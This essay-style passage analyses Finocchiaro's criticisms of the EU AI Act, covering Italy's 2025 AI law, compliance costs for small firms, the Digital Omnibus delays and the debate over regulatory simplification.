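The 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its intended use, but general-purpose models don't have a single intended use. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the negotiators added rules for the models themselves. All providers must supply documentation and a summary of the training material, with some exceptions for open models. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations), the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its provider must also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and secure it against cyberattacks.

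France, Germany and Italy at first opposed this two-tier system, arguing that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself. They were right that the system departs from technological neutrality, but without rules on models the Act would have been out of date before it took effect.

The scholarship of 2025 therefore separates neutrality from durability. It finds that a provision helps the Act last if it widens what the law can reach, whether or not the provision is neutral. The details are mixed:

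- The broad definition of AI helps, because it can cover techniques that don't exist yet.
- Technical standards and amendments by the Commission make the Act easier to update, but they take decisions away from elected politicians.
- Providers of high-risk systems have to manage "reasonably foreseeable" risks, which leaves out some of the surprises that powerful models may bring.
- The Commission can add high-risk uses only within the areas that the annex already lists.

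These findings come from reading the Act and related policy documents, so they concern how well the Act could adapt, and enforcement may turn out differently. Still, they complicate Finocchiaro's argument. The threshold of 10^25 operations is the kind of technical detail she warns against, and it will become outdated. But the Commission can change the number without a new law, so a specific rule that is quick to amend may last longer than a vague one.

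### Italy's attempt

Italy has since passed a law that looks rather like "principles in general, rules by sector". Law 132 of 23 September 2025 opens with principles for the research, development and use of AI, then deals with particular fields, including health care, disability, work and the courts.

The opening article promotes a "correct, transparent and responsible" use of AI with human beings at the centre. Burelli (2026), in *Commento all'art. 1*, finds that it adds no aims to those of the AI Act, and that the repetition may do harm. Italian authorities could interpret the repeated principles in their own way, although the EU uses regulations to make law uniform. People might also not realise that their protection comes from EU law, which they can invoke against a conflicting Italian statute. The EU's Court of Justice criticized Italy in 1973 for reproducing European regulations in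 national law.

The article also requires courts and officials to interpret the Italian law in line with the AI Act. Burelli considers this superfluous, because the Act already applies in Italy and prevails over national law.

Burelli suspects that the Italian legislator hurried because AI was getting so much media attention, which is close to Finocchiaro's complaint about the urge to regulate. The Italian law did come early, since the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply only from 2 December 2027, after an amendment (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

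Italy's law is an imperfect test of Finocchiaro's idea, since it adds principles to a detailed EU law that already contained them. But a company in Milan with a hiring system can't do much with the instruction to be correct and responsible. Any changes the Italian law makes for that company will probably come from its chapter on sectors and the decrees it authorises the government to issue.

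## The book's criticisms of the EU AI Act

Finocchiaro's criticisms of the AI Act are closely tied to her view of why the EU wrote it. In her 2022 essay in the public law quarterly, she outlines three models of regulation. The United States lets technology companies regulate themselves and relies on antitrust law, China directs them through the state, and Europe makes rules. She argues that because Europe produces little AI of its own, it competes with the other two through lawmaking. An article on her law firm's website, *Strumenti e consapevolezza necessari per proteggere i diritti degli europei* (2023), gives the same explanation and adds that Europe wants to assert its "digital sovereignty".

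Finocchiaro writes that this sovereignty also has an internal aim, which is to stop EU member states from passing 27 different laws. She gives this aim little weight, but it deserves more, because a company that sells hiring software across Europe is better off with one law than with 27, even if no other country copies that law.

The "Brussels effect" does depend on others copying EU rules. A foreign company that wants European customers has to follow European law, and may then follow it everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two. Its own government can then pass a similar law without much resistance. The GDPR spread this way, but Tosi (2025) thinks it is now clear that the AI Act won't repeat that success. According to an article in Il Sole 24 Ore, the benefits of the Brussels effect have faded and its drawbacks have grown. This may be slightly too pessimistic, since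 South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also puts special duties on "high-impact" systems. But if few countries copy the Act, its main justification has to be what it does for people in Europe.

### What the provider of a high-risk system has to do

Suppose a 12-person firm makes software that ranks CVs, which is a high-risk use. Before the first sale, the firm must complete the risk management, data checks, documentation and other steps required for the CE mark. For example, it must check whether the software might mark down women who took time off to have children, and keep looking for such problems as long as the software is in use. It must also register the software in an EU database and make the results clear enough for recruiters to interpret. For hiring software, the firm carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside inspector.

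The firm doesn't have to do any of this yet. The duties for systems that analyse CVs, evaluate exams or assess loan applications were due to start in August 2026, as Euronews (2025) reported when the Commission announced a delay. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, and is meant to make the Act's application more proportionate and predictable (Tufarelli and La Porta, 2026).

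The Omnibus also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nude ones. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

### Is the Act too rigid?

Finocchiaro's objection is that the legislator fixes the high-risk list in advance, while the GDPR leaves the assessment of risk to the controller.

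The two laws differ less than this suggests. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system also has to find and reduce the system's risks. The provider can argue that a system on the list isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow task, such as converting CVs into a common format, but it must document its reasons. The GDPR also has fixed lists. For example, it gives genetic and health data special protection whoever holds them.

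Her criticism is strongest for dangerous systems that are missing from the Act's high-risk list. Their providers have no high-risk duties, whereas a general principle of accountability would require them to consider the risks.

General-purpose models were such a case, and the Commission's power to add uses in areas already on the list wouldn't have helped. Legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared, so they could fix the gap in the draft. If the draft had become law in 2022, they would have needed a new law. Simoncini (2025) sees a similar gap in the final text, which doesn't mention artificial general intelligence among the banned systems, and blames the speed of technical change.

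Accountability would have covered the developers of these models from the start, but it is harder to enforce than fixed duties that are already in place. Each developer would have decided for itself how much testing was enough while competing with the others, and a regulator would have struggled to prove that a developer had tested too little.

The EU had to amend the Act to ban nudification apps because the Commission can't add a ban on its own, which looks like more evidence of rigidity. The amendment took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is quick for an EU law. But these apps had existed since at least 2019, so legislators could have known about them when they wrote the Act. Accountability wouldn't have helped either, because someone who sells an app for undressing people in photos isn't going to assess the risks honestly and close the business.

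### Small firms and the cost of compliance

Finocchiaro wrote in 2022 that large companies would probably cope with the required plans, certificates and markings, but that these requirements would be a heavy expense for small firms and start-ups and a risk for researchers. She thought this mattered particularly for Italy. According to Scalera, the book makes the same objection, that every business has the same duties regardless of size.

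Nobody has measured what the high-risk duties cost because they don't apply yet, and forecasts vary widely. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Providers also need a quality management system, and a study for the Commission estimated that a firm without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up.

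Whichever forecast is closer, much of the cost is fixed, which supports Finocchiaro. If compliance costs €100,000, a provider with 2,000 customers has to recover €50 from each, while one with 20 customers has to recover €5,000 from each.

The Act does give small firms some relief. They can use a simplified form for the technical documentation, pay lower fees for conformity assessment and get free priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test new systems under supervision. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is normally €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small firms it is whichever is lower. The CV firm, with a turnover of €2 million, would therefore risk at most €60,000. The reduced assessment fees were already in the draft Act, and Finocchiaro doubted in a footnote that they would help much.

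According to the consultancy Iason (2026), the Omnibus extends relief to small mid-caps, companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. It keeps the risk-based structure. The relief partly supports Finocchiaro's criticism, because EU politicians evidently came to think that the original burden was too heavy. But they were right not to exempt small firms from the duties themselves, because a company of twelve people can sell software that screens a million CVs, and its mistakes harm applicants as much as a large company's would.

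Accountability probably wouldn't lower compliance costs either. A bakery with a mailing list has to assess its own risks under the GDPR, but the AI Act lets it use a spam filter without a risk assessment because the legislator has already decided that the risk is minimal. The classification that Finocchiaro finds rigid spares most small businesses from doing their own assessments.

Under accountability, the CV firm might have fewer compulsory documents to write, but it would have to work out what was sufficient and would probably pay a lawyer to help. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, criticized the weight of EU regulation in his 2024 report on competitiveness. An opinion article in Euronews (2025) cites him as saying that the GDPR raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20 per cent compared with American ones. The figure shows that a law built on accountability can be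 expensive, but it covers the whole GDPR, so it doesn't isolate the cost of accountability.

An interviewee discussing the coming negotiations on the EU's simplification package said in The Parliament Magazine's *Q&A* that companies worry less about the cost of following rules than about unclear interpretations by different authorities. If that's right, accountability could make things worse for small firms, since it leaves more to interpret. Draghi similarly calls the AI Act "another source of uncertainty", so detailed duties haven't solved the problem either.

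### Bureaucracy without better protection

Finocchiaro thinks the most important question is whether the Act protects people from the dangers that prompted it, such as discrimination. Scalera reports that she fears the European AI market will become more bureaucratic while people's rights become no safer. Without the new tools she found missing from the draft in 2022, people would mostly have to rely on their GDPR rights to see, delete or move their data.

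Finocchiaro was still unsure a year later, in June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its version of the text. That month, in *Intelligenza artificiale e diritti individuali a perimetro ancora incerto*, Finocchiaro, Paolucci and Pollicino (2023) compared the EU's hurry to regulate to a gold rush and warned that not everything in it was gold.

The final Act includes two rights that the 2021 draft lacked. Anyone who believes someone has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. People can also ask for an explanation of a decision that relies on a high-risk system and seriously affects them. If the CV software rejected a woman, she could ask the employer what part it played and what the main elements of the decision were.

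These rights weaken Finocchiaro's criticism but don't fully answer it. Neither gets the woman an interview or any money. Under the GDPR, she can go to court if a data protection authority ignores her complaint for three months. Under the AI Act, the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its inspections. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, which is close to what Finocchiaro wanted, but a job applicant probably doesn't count as a consumer. Simoncini adds that the Act's requirement of human oversight is weaker than the GDPR's right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, but the woman keeps that right because the AI Act doesn't replace the GDPR.

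The delay in the Omnibus supports Finocchiaro's other complaint, that the EU relies too much on technical standards. One of the main reasons the Commission proposed the delay was that committees hadn't finished the standards for high-risk systems in time. Until December 2027, the CV firm doesn't have to keep the logs and documentation that would make an explanation useful to applicants.

The ban on nudification apps is evidence against Finocchiaro's criticism, because it protects people directly and doesn't depend on a certificate. The Omnibus also creates a new legal basis for using personal data to correct bias. This could help reduce discrimination, since a company can't tell whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority if it isn't allowed to know who belongs to that minority.

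### Fortresses and bridges

Finocchiaro ends the book with a warning against isolation. In a sentence that Scalera quotes, she writes that if Europe wants to build "fortresses", it must also build "bridges" to other legal systems. It isn't clear whether Scalera or Finocchiaro made the accompanying remark that American and Chinese principles seem close to European ones. As evidence, Scalera's footnotes cite President Biden's order, which required AI developers to share test results with the US government, and China's measures on generative AI, which followed two sets of Chinese AI principles from 2019.

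The American half of this evidence didn't last, because President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration soon became hostile to European digital law in general. *Europe refuses to back down on regulating U.S. Big Tech* (Meyer, 2025) described Trump's threats as early as February. *Trump's trade war collides with EU's moves on Big Tech* (Axios, 2025) reports that in April the EU fined Apple and Meta under its competition rules for digital markets, and that the White House signalled that many kinds of foreign regulation could lead to tariffs.

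In an August statement quoted by Startupbusiness, Trump threatened to impose additional tariffs on countries that have digital taxes or regulations and to limit exports of American chips to them. Eunews' *Trump threatens countries over digital regulations; EU fires back* (2025) reports the EU's reply that it makes its own rules.

Most of this quarrel was about competition, online content and taxes, so it doesn't show that the AI Act isolated Europe. It does show that convergence was a poor description of US federal policy after January 2025. (American states are another matter, since the Senate refused in July 2025 to stop them from passing their own AI laws.)

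The Chinese half has held up better, at least on the surface. Since September 2025, China has required labels on AI-generated content, much as the AI Act does for deepfakes. But its rules on generative AI also require services to uphold "core socialist values", which is not a European principle. Finocchiaro contrasted the three models in 2022, and in May 2026 she wrote that fundamental rights distinguish European culture from that of other countries, which is hard to reconcile with much convergence.

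Her advice to build bridges could still be right even if the other side has moved further away, but loosening European law may not be the way to do it. On 24 November 2025, five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the United States asked for "more balanced" digital rules in exchange for a deal on steel, according to Eunews' *US administration presses EU for big-tech* (2025), so the proposal had not satisfied it. *Reining in the US 'tech-industrial complex'* (2025), from the EU's security research institute, EUISS, recommends that Europe stand its ground and cooperate where political interests overlap.

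One link between the EU and the United States on AI regulation is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which both signed in September 2024, although the United States did so under the Biden administration.

### Simplification and its opponents

In 2025 and 2026 Finocchiaro turned increasingly to simplifying EU law. Studio Legale Finocchiaro posted her article "Artificial intelligence, Europe has the duty to simplify" in April 2025 and a HuffPost interview on the same theme ten days later. That September it posted another HuffPost interview with her, headlined with a warning that Trump's defence of American technology companies makes everything negotiable, "even the rules". So she was worried about outside pressure on EU law as well as its complexity.

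That autumn, Finocchiaro (2025), in *Italian law is moving towards simplification, especially in the health sector*, complained that everyone calls for simplification but few practise it. She wrote that helping reliable AI spread is at least as important as limiting its risks, and welcomed sandboxes as a chance to test rules as well as technology. She also welcomed Italy's new deepfake offence, which a commission she belongs to had proposed, so she evidently doesn't object to every new rule about a particular use of AI. The ban on nudification apps is quite similar to that offence.

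In May 2026, after negotiators had agreed on the AI part of the Omnibus, Finocchiaro (2026) wrote in *Ridurre le norme non equivale a indebolire i diritti* that the Omnibus made only adjustments and that the mountain had given birth to a mouse. She praised, however, a proposal in the other part of the package, on data and cybersecurity law, to let companies report incidents through a single contact point.

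Finocchiaro argues that simplifying regulation is so hard because people confuse it with deregulation and assume that fewer rules mean weaker rights. Lawyers also want a detailed rule for every case, to avoid the risk of interpreting a general one. As a result, she writes, even the GDPR's principle of accountability seems lost among recommendations, guidelines and codes.

This admission is awkward because accountability is her alternative to the AI Act's fixed classification. If guidelines displaced it within eight years of the GDPR taking effect, the same would probably happen in a law on AI. She blames lawyers for being timid, but a small firm facing a large fine has good reason to ask for instructions.

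Some supporters of lighter regulation share her disappointment. Shortly before the formal proposal, Nestoras and Mantas (2025) concluded in *EU Digital Omnibus*, a briefing for a pro-market think tank, that the package reorganises EU rules without reducing their overall burden. The European Commission was more optimistic, forecasting in *Digital Package* (2025) savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers the whole package, so the AI Act's share could be small.

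Opponents of the package think it goes too far. Palascino (2026) argues that "simplification" doesn't capture its implications, because a series of small changes could shift the direction of EU digital law. Borghi (2026), in *Verso un'austerity dei diritti digitali (e non solo)*, calls it "austerity" for fundamental rights. De Minico warned in September 2025, before the proposal, that simplification isn't fair if industry lobbies dictate the rules, because the people who have to live with the result are absent from the negotiations.

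Finocchiaro correctly argues that removing a rule doesn't always remove a right. If a company reports a cyberattack once instead of three times, nobody loses any protection. But the 16-month delay for hiring software leaves applicants without safeguards that the EU had promised them. Promositalia's *AI Act, GDPR and the Digital Omnibus* criticizes a proposed change to the GDPR that would also reduce protection. Companies would have to notify the authorities of a data breach only if the risk to people was high, and would have 96 hours instead of 72.

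Borghi and Promositalia object mostly to changes in data protection law, but their objections matter for the AI Act too. Finocchiaro expected people harmed by AI to depend largely on their rights under the GDPR. If the EU weakens those rights, her complaint that the Act brings bureaucracy without better protection will become more convincing.
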